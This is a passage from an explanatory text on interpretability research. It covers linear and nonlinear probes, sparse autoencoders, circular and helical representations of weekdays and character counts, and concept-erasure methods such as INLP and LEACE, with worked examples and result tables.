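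Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got the whole board right with the first layer at which the logit lens got all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. It could happen even when the probes only had to get the squares relevant to the legal moves right. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggested that the model combines the board with simpler shortcuts, which work better when few squares are empty.

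The probes also became less accurate late in the game. This may be partly because the labels are assigned as if the players always alternate turns, but a player with no legal move has to pass.

The difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses is even clearer in smaller models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study, found that a linear probe could read the board even in a one-layer version, but only deeper models used the board to choose moves.

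### Features learned without labels

Choosing the wrong label is impossible if the method needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features, chosen from a large set. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then have to work out what each feature means.

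*How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders with linear probes at every layer of Othello-GPT. In the first layer, the autoencoder features that stood out were related to corners and edges. Those in the second and fourth layers also involved the central squares, whose discs often change colour. Features that predicted whether a disc could still change colour were most common in layers 2 to 4. The linear probes simply became more accurate with depth. Du and colleagues concluded that autoencoders give more robust insight into the separate features at each layer.

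The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For disc colour, Du and colleagues kept features that distinguished the states of a square with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they did use labels. Their maps also count selected features for one method but neurons whose weights resemble the probe for the other. Results for the "stable disc" features varied between training runs, and they acknowledged that these features might instead detect edges and corners. Their project page, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, describes the work as a first attempt by non-experts.

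Editing a model's internal state allows a more direct comparison of probes and autoencoders. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar edited a chess model's representation of the board and measured success by the probability of legal moves. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on autoencoder features. This favours probes when the researcher already knows the right property, while autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows it, as long as someone can recognise the feature once it appears.

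### Does a readable board count as a world model?

Li and colleagues called the board a world model, meaning an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. In 2025, researchers still disagreed about how much the evidence supports this claim.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argued that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how information is arranged as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and tested whether a linear map could align the final activations of one with those of another. Alignment was up to 99% accurate, even when the method had no matched examples to learn from. They considered this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

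Similarity between the models' final activations is arguably weaker evidence than the editing experiments. The move predictions are computed from these activations, so models that have all learned to predict the same legal moves should have similar ones, however they arrived at them. Yuan and Søgaard also found that predicting two moves in a row was harder than predicting one. After training on all the random games, the models had error rates below 0.1% for one move but between 2.8% and 6.2% for two. A model with a fully reliable representation of the board should be able to continue from its own move almost as well as from anyone else's.

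Du and colleagues were more sceptical, citing work by Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether models treat identical situations identically. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and the same moves are then legal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this test. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

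Cao and colleagues concluded that a model can depend on memorised statistics even when a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly. Li and colleagues' results suggest a less surprising explanation, because their probes could not read the board that accurately from the model trained on championship games. Their best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong for that model, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random games. The two models may differ because expert games cover a narrow range of positions, so a model can predict moves without tracking the board exactly.

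Even the better model, which was trained on random games, does not follow the rules perfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. This is compatible with its 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. The model represents the board and uses it, but it also uses shortcuts. The term "world model" is therefore misleading if it suggests a complete simulation of the game.

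### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can fail to detect a property for reasons other than the property being absent from the model. The model may store a closely related property instead, as the Othello model did when it represented each disc's owner rather than its colour. The information may be at another layer or token position, or it may be encoded nonlinearly. The probe may also have had too few training examples.

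A probe's failure is therefore stronger evidence that a property is absent when the probe would have been more likely to detect it if present. Suppose a property is equally likely to be present or absent, and linear probes miss 40% of the properties that are present. A failure then raises the probability of absence from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. If the probes missed only 5%, the probability would rise to 95%. Researchers can estimate the miss rate by running the same procedure on properties they know the model represents.

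When a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the next step is to look for a second variable that flips the property's sign. Training separate linear probes for each value of that variable, as Nanda did with odd and even moves, is an easy way to test for this. If both probes succeed but need opposite directions, the label is probably a product of two simpler features. If the separate probes also fail, the information may have a more complicated form, or the nonlinear probe may have computed the property itself. A negative result is most useful when reported with the label, layer, position and kind of probe. In Othello, linear probes did fail to read black and white from the activations, but it was wrong to conclude that the board wasn't linearly represented.

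## Days of the week, places and counts as geometric shapes

Each square in the Othello experiments has one of three labels, but dates have an order, cities have positions on a map, and the days of the week have an order that repeats. A probe for these properties can output numbers instead of picking a label. Researchers choose which numbers it should output, and that choice affects what they can learn about how the model arranges its activations.

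### Reading a map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama 2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. At every layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts latitude and longitude from the activation. Other datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, and three kinds of date. The weights W minimise

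|Y − AW|² + λ|W|²

where each row of A is an activation, the matching row of Y holds the correct coordinates or date, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

The scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. The table gives R² on held-out names for the 70-billion-parameter model at 60% depth.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
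|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe was never more than 0.015 better, so a weighted sum reads nearly everything that this larger probe could.

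A probe can produce a map from a model's activations even if the model has no map, as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out. Suppose the activations contain only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe can weight each country's feature by that country's coordinates, which places every city at the centre of its country. This is accurate enough for a high score. The probe would have learned the geography from its labels, because the activations only identify the country each city is in.

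To test this, they left every place in one country out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing. A probe that relied only on country features would not locate places in an unseen country this accurately. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence, because the model could still have features for larger regions. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), so the evidence for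 a common scale is stronger for dates than for places.

To test whether the model uses the map, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. They found one in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing its activity at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the model's predicted dates, though it comes from only three examples. For places, they switched off single neurons and found the largest increases in error on text such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". A model could predict that word by knowing the continent, without any coordinates.

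### Three probes for one week

Days of the week show more clearly how the choice of numbers matters. Suppose the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and a model places day k at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle. Neighbouring days are then 51.4° apart, and the activation has two entries, x = cos(2πk/7) and y = sin(2πk/7).

| Day | k | Activation (x, y) | Best linear prediction of k |
|---|---|---|---|
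| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) | 4.0 |

A seven-way linear classifier gets every day right. It can give day j the score x·cos(2πj/7) + y·sin(2πj/7), which equals the cosine of the angle between the activation and day j and is therefore highest for the correct day. But this accuracy is no evidence that the days form a circle, because a classifier would also be perfect if the model gave each day its own direction at right angles to the others.

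A regression onto the numbers 0 to 6 does badly. Its best formula, 3 − x − 2.08y, has an R² of 0.66. The largest errors are for Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours on the circle but have labels 6 apart. A regression onto the cosine and sine fits perfectly because these labels have no such jump.

A linear probe can fit the cosine and sine perfectly even when a real model doesn't arrange the days in a circle. If the average activations for the seven days differ along six independent directions, a linear regression can match any seven targets exactly, including a circle with the days in the wrong order. A stricter test fits the probe to six days and checks where it places the seventh, much as Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on held-out countries.

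### How the circle turned up

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circle without searching specifically for weekdays. They started with features learned by sparse autoencoders. Because these features can only have positive strengths, two are too few to rebuild every point on a circle, and training penalises using many at once. An autoencoder therefore tends to learn many features that lie in the circle's plane and have similar directions. The researchers grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

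In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, one group showed the days of the week in a circle, another the months and a third the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The paper ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 automatically by measuring whether a rotation could split the points into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are rarely active together. A circle can't be split into independent parts, because knowing x leaves only two possible values of y. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

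The intervention experiments used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2's activations also contain the circle, but it answered only 8 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

In both larger models, the activations at the day's token also formed a circle when plotted along their two main directions. Engels and colleagues reduced these activations to five principal components and fitted a probe to the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything else in it to the average over all prompts. In "two days from Saturday", for example, Saturday is at 257°, and two more steps reach 360°, which is Monday. Moving the activation from Saturday's point to Thursday's should change the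 answer from Monday to Saturday.

In the early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect on the answers' scores as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last position. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored an average of 2.58 higher than the old one, making it about 13 times as probable. A probe fitted in the plane that the autoencoder had found did slightly worse at layer 8 (2.01), but it also worked at layer 6 without refitting (2.32), where the ordinary probe from layer 8 had no effect.

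### Does the model add days on the circle?

These interventions show that the model gets the day in the question from the circle, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle, although Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

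The addition happens at the last position in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. In 63% of the months questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation still produced the correct sum, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

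This calculation does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 are at the same point, so a number's position gives its last digit. Only 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of this computation, and switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. These results come from one model, and Mistral 7B may work differently.

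It is also unclear whether points between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

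Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation from one day's point towards the centre of the circle instead of around it, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A cosine-and-sine probe will still output an angle halfway between Monday and Tuesday if someone puts an activation there, but that angle may not correspond to anything the model represents. Weekdays are discrete, so the conclusion may not extend to continuous quantities.

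### Counting characters along a curve

Many texts have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that predicts such text has to know when to start a new line. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear regression on the activation after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

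The average activations for counts of 1 to 150 instead form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation, and in the first three the curve resembles a helix. The same data can give a nearly perfect regression because a helix also rises as it turns. An invented activation for count c makes this concrete:

(c/150, cos(2πc/50), sin(2πc/50))

Multiplying the first entry by 150 gives the count exactly, so a linear probe would recover it perfectly. But that entry accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The other two entries form a circle, on which counts of 20 and 21 are 0.126 apart, about 19 times their difference of 0.007 in the first entry.

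Gurnee and colleagues gave two reasons for the curve. The first is that a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or gaps so small that noise would blur them.

The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line's width, and attention compares vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If each quantity were a single number, this would give their product, which grows as either one grows and doesn't peak when they match. For two points on a circle, it gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they coincide. Rotating one point by a fixed angle moves this peak to where the count is slightly below the width. Several attention heads in the model do something similar, each with a different offset, and together they estimate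 how many characters remain.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Gurnee and colleagues took a sentence whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the part of the activation representing the count with the average for other counts, changing only the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line. They had first tried probes and patching without much success, and later realised that, as with disc colour in Othello, they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly.

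The helix is only an approximation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's activations for counts from 20 to 300 and got an R² of 0.18. The paper also used the helix as a target for further training. The resulting model misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced straight line and 4.6 when the model trained on the task itself.

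### Two meanings of "linear"

The character count is linear in the sense that a linear probe can predict it from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. But it is not represented along a single direction, because most of the difference between one count and another lies outside the probe's direction. Engels and colleagues similarly describe their circles as linear in that each lies within a flat plane, though no single direction in that plane contains the circle.

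Evidence that information is linearly decodable is often taken as evidence that a model represents it linearly. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, found that linear and nonlinear probes performed almost equally well, and took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The comparison supports only the claim about decodability.

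The difference matters most for interventions. In the invented helix, suppose a researcher tries to change the count from 20 to 45 by adding 25/150 to the first entry. The probe now reads 45, but the other two entries still give the point on the circle for 20, which is directly opposite the point for 45. If later layers use the circle, the change will have little effect or produce an activation that matches no count. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model ignores the count. Moving the activation along the curve avoids this problem.

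### Which functions a weighted sum can read

Researchers can probe for many properties of the same day, such as its position in the week, whether it falls on a weekend, or whether a class meets that day. Each property is a function that assigns a value to every day. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such functions and introduces linear field probing, a method for extracting them from activations.

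For the circle, the answer takes one line. A linear probe computes

w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ + b = A cos(θ − φ) + b

where A and φ depend on the weights. Whatever the training labels, the output is a wave that rises and falls once a week. With a cut-off, such a wave can separate the weekend from the other days, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, since a straight line cuts the circle into two unbroken runs of days. To read that timetable, the activation also needs waves that repeat two or three times a week. With all three pairs of cosine and sine, a linear probe can read any function of the seven days.

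Bau Lab summarises a similar general rule, which uses the table of dot products between the model's vectors for every pair of days, after subtracting the average vector from each. The table's eigenvectors are patterns over the days. A linear probe can read any weighted sum of the patterns with non-zero eigenvalues, plus a constant, and no other functions. Patterns with small eigenvalues need large weights, which also amplify noise, so a probe may miss them in practice.

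This explains an odd pattern in the character counts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier with one output for each count. Each output was strongest at its own count, fell off on both sides, and then rose slightly again further away. A sharp peak needs many waves, and six dimensions hold only a few, so the result is a broad peak with ripples.

Researchers can also let the data determine which functions to probe for. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data to fit flexible functions of the release date together with the directions that predict them. In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, it found several such functions, which trace a curve through the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 regression had predicted one of them, the date itself.

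*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used a different check, with probes that classify activations by a normal distribution's mean, which ranged from 300 to 700. Averaging the probes for 300 and 400 gave a working probe for 350 without retraining, which would not happen if each value had its own unrelated direction.

Ordinary text may be enough to produce these shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. The eigenvectors of a table of these frequencies are therefore waves, and the cosine and sine with one cycle a year place the months on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as those between musical chords, where it predicts the circle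 of fifths.

Karkada and colleagues gave a similar explanation for years and for the coordinates of cities. They proved it for simple word-embedding models and found that its predictions also matched large language models. The circle of months still appeared when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because other words also indicate the season. This strengthens the objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's map. A model could arrange cities by location because nearby cities appear in similar texts, even if it never uses that arrangement to work out where a city is.

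## Removing what a probe finds to see whether the model uses it

To test whether a property that a probe detects, such as a city's location, affects the output, researchers remove it from the activations and see what changes. Removing exactly that property is difficult. If some of it remains, a property that the model needs can seem useless, and if the edit also removes other information, almost any property can seem essential.

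### Readable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a case in which the property could not help the model. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set of about 70,000 pairs, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense gave no clue to the answer. They then tested whether a nonlinear probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

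Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which came from an earlier training task. With random starting vectors, the two scores were 63.1% and 63.8%. The scores within each pair are nearly equal, which shows that a property can be readable without being needed. This doesn't show that usefulness has no effect on readability, since the networks trained on mixed tenses may not have needed tense either.

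Probes can detect even pure noise in a model's input. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used the task of deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units, so spare capacity may partly explain why models keep irrelevant information.

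### Projecting out a direction

The simplest removal uses the direction defined by a linear probe's weights. Scale that direction to length 1 and call it w. The edited activation is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the dot product w · h is 3, so the edit subtracts 3w = (1.8, 2.4) from h and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The result has no component along w, because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. After the edit, the probe gives the same score to every activation. The model then continues its run from the edited activations.

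The property may still be in the representation after the edit, however. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which two entries both store the property y, so h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first entry, the edit produces (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The effect on the output depends on which entry the later layers read. The model fails if they read the first, even though the information is still available, while the output stays the same if they read the second, even though the model uses the property.

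*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deals with this by repeating the removal. Each round trains a new linear classifier on what remains and projects out the directions it uses. The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. With many classes, each round can remove dozens of directions.

In the example with two copies, one projection would have been enough with a better choice of direction. If y is +1 or −1, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and projecting out the direction between them turns every activation into (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this approach, called mean projection, on gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

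*LEACE* (2023) proves why this works. A linear predictor can improve on a constant guess if and only if the average activation differs between classes. The proof that it can't improve when the averages are equal relies on standard training penalties being convex, which means a class's average penalty is at least the penalty for its average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction for the average activation. If that activation is the same for every class, always giving that one prediction does at least as well.

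Many edits make the averages equal, and the LEACE method chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the property, and undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [v · (h − μ)] / (v · δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The edit moves each activation along δ, by an amount that v measures.

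In the invented pun example, the six training sentences average (3, 2) for puns and (0, 1) for plain sentences, so δ = (3, 1), and v points along (5, −1). The edit moves pun A from (2, 1) to about (1.36, 0.79). Both classes then average (1.5, 1.5), and logistic regression can do no better than give every sentence a probability of one half. A cut-off on the second entry would still classify four of the six correctly, because the guarantee is about the average penalty, not accuracy.

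### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove six properties from the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 entries. They then measured how often BERT still output the correct word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy before the removal was 94%. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

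| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
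| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes detect phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. When the words were hidden and BERT had to fill them in, removing it lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the information was removed.

Removing part-of-speech information clearly reduced BERT's accuracy, particularly on function words. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags in the version with hidden words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

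Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with six properties a correlation would have to be at least about 0.89 to be significant. Raw probe accuracy is also hard to compare between properties. For names, for example, always choosing the most common label would score 86%. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since they show that removing a property a probe can read may have almost no effect.

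The size of the other effects depends heavily on how one removes the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. The table gives word accuracy after each removal; accuracy before removal was again 94%.

| Property | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE | As many random directions as LEACE |
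|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than removing random directions. INLP had applied 765 projections for the 45 part-of-speech tags, which leaves very little of a 768-entry activation regardless of their directions. LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and the random control then had almost no effect. BERT therefore uses part of speech to predict words, but most of the collapse in the original experiment probably came from losing other information. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing because INLP did no harm there, even though it tends to remove too much.

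### Which layer to erase

A property can be easiest to read at one layer, while removing it matters most at another. *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. The effect was small until layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although probes read these tags best at earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed 360 directions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

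A small effect at an early layer is also hard to interpret, because later layers can restore the property. Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the words visible. New probes at later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers could recover the tags from information that the linear removal had missed, or from other words through attention.

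Erasing the property at every layer prevents much of this recovery. *LEACE* works through the layers in order, fitting each layer's edit to activations that already reflect the earlier edits. In LLaMA 7B, removing part of speech this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also makes the class averages equal raised it to 3.24, so two methods with the same guarantee can give very different estimates of how much a property matters.

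In Pythia 12B, using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, above the 2.66 bits for a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so the edits probably also disrupted other computations.

### Training a new probe after the removal

Many studies remove only the probe's own direction and treat the change in output as a test of whether the model needs the property. Jiang checked this on small networks trained to output the same property that the probe reads:

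- Parity is whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far.
- The permutation task tracks the order of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations, with six possible orders.
- The bracket task counts how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

The networks had four layers and activations of 128 entries. They included a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each network four times on each task, for 60 runs in total.

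After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new probe for the bracket transformer scored 1.000, the same as the original. For Mamba on parity, the score went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the score changed by no more than 0.02. Scores also recovered with new probes when Jiang removed every direction that the original probe used (ten for brackets).

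The effect on the networks' own answers varied much more. The bracket transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy above chance, while no network lost more than 4.9% on parity and permutations. The property was still readable in all of the networks after the edit, so the edit tested only whether they depend on one particular direction, not how they perform without the property. The usual conclusion, that the first network uses the property and the others don't, therefore doesn't follow.

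Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions. The table shows the accuracy lost as a share of the network's accuracy above chance, with the loss from removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Task and network | New probe's accuracy at the end | Loss with 32 directions removed | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 66% (chance 50%) | 51.6% (0.0%) | 94.5% (0.1%) |
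| Parity, Mamba | 51% | 36.8% (0.0%) | 46.4% (0.0%) |
| Permutations, transformer | 19% (chance 17%) | 49.1% (0.4%) | 96.8% (3.9%) |
| Permutations, Mamba | 22% | 42.7% (0.0%) | 97.4% (1.0%) |
| Brackets, transformer | 31% (chance 9%) | 82.9% (3.8%) | 93.2% (58.6%) |
| Brackets, LSTM | 42% | 57.1% (28.1%) | 85.7% (63.1%) |

On parity and permutations, the tested layer was usually the last, with little more than the output step after it, so the networks had to use the property there to answer correctly. The tiny losses from removing one direction were therefore false negatives. This makes these networks a good test of the method, though the larger losses add little to what was already known about them.

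The bracket results are harder to interpret because removing 100 of 128 directions does great damage whichever ones they are. The comparison at 32 directions is fairer, and it still shows a clear effect for the transformer but a less certain one for the LSTM.

Results also varied between runs. In one of the four runs of Mamba on parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Parity was presumably still encoded in a form that the new probe couldn't detect.

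Parity has two classes, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to make the class averages equal. INLP needed dozens because it removes the classifier's direction at each step, so the large numbers don't show that the networks spread parity across most of their activations. INLP may also have removed other useful information. Random directions don't fully control for this, since they are less likely to contain anything the network needs. Repeating the test with LEACE would show how much of the loss is due to parity itself.

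Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. On parity, INLP reduced their accuracy above chance by 71% and 89%, respectively, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. On brackets, the layer where the probe was most accurate was again not the layer where removal did the most harm. Mamba's probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), where removing its direction caused a 0.7% loss in the model's performance. Four layers earlier, the same edit caused a 46% loss, though the size of the loss varied widely between runs.

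### Four possible outcomes

Bau Lab teaches beginners to compare the probe's result with that of an intervention. The table adds the conditions that the experiments above suggest.

| Probe | Output after the intervention | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Changes | The property is readable, and the output depends on something that the edit changed. If random edits of the same size do much less and other properties stay intact, the model probably uses the property. |
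| Succeeds | Stays the same | If a new probe can no longer read the property, the model doesn't need it in linearly readable form at this layer for this task. If a new probe can read it, nothing follows. |
| Fails | Changes | The activation matters, but the model may store the property in a form the probe can't read, or the edit may have changed something else. |
| Fails | Stays the same | There is no evidence that the property is present or used here. It may still be at another layer or position. |

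Bau Lab describes the second outcome as information that is present but not causally used. That conclusion is too strong if the intervention removed only one direction, because other copies of the property may remain. It is safer for patching, the intervention in Bau Lab's example, because replacing the whole activation replaces every copy at that position. But when patching does change the output, any of the replaced information could be responsible.

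Othello-GPT is an example of the third outcome. Linear probes could barely distinguish black discs from white ones, but editing the model's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Linear erasure would not have revealed that the model uses this information. In the simplified version with two features, both colours have the same average activation, so LEACE would remove nothing.

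Some of the Othello edits, and experiments with a direction for truth, add a direction instead of removing one. Adding a direction tests whether changing the property is enough to change the output, while removing it tests whether the model needs the property.

### How interventions can mislead

Editing an activation may produce one that the model would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such activations are almost unavoidable when researchers swap single entries between activations often enough. On the circle of weekdays, for example, Monday is at (1.00, 0.00) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Combining Monday's first entry with Wednesday's second gives (1.00, 0.97), which is 1.39 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. No day is at that point, and nothing in training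 determined how later layers should respond to it.

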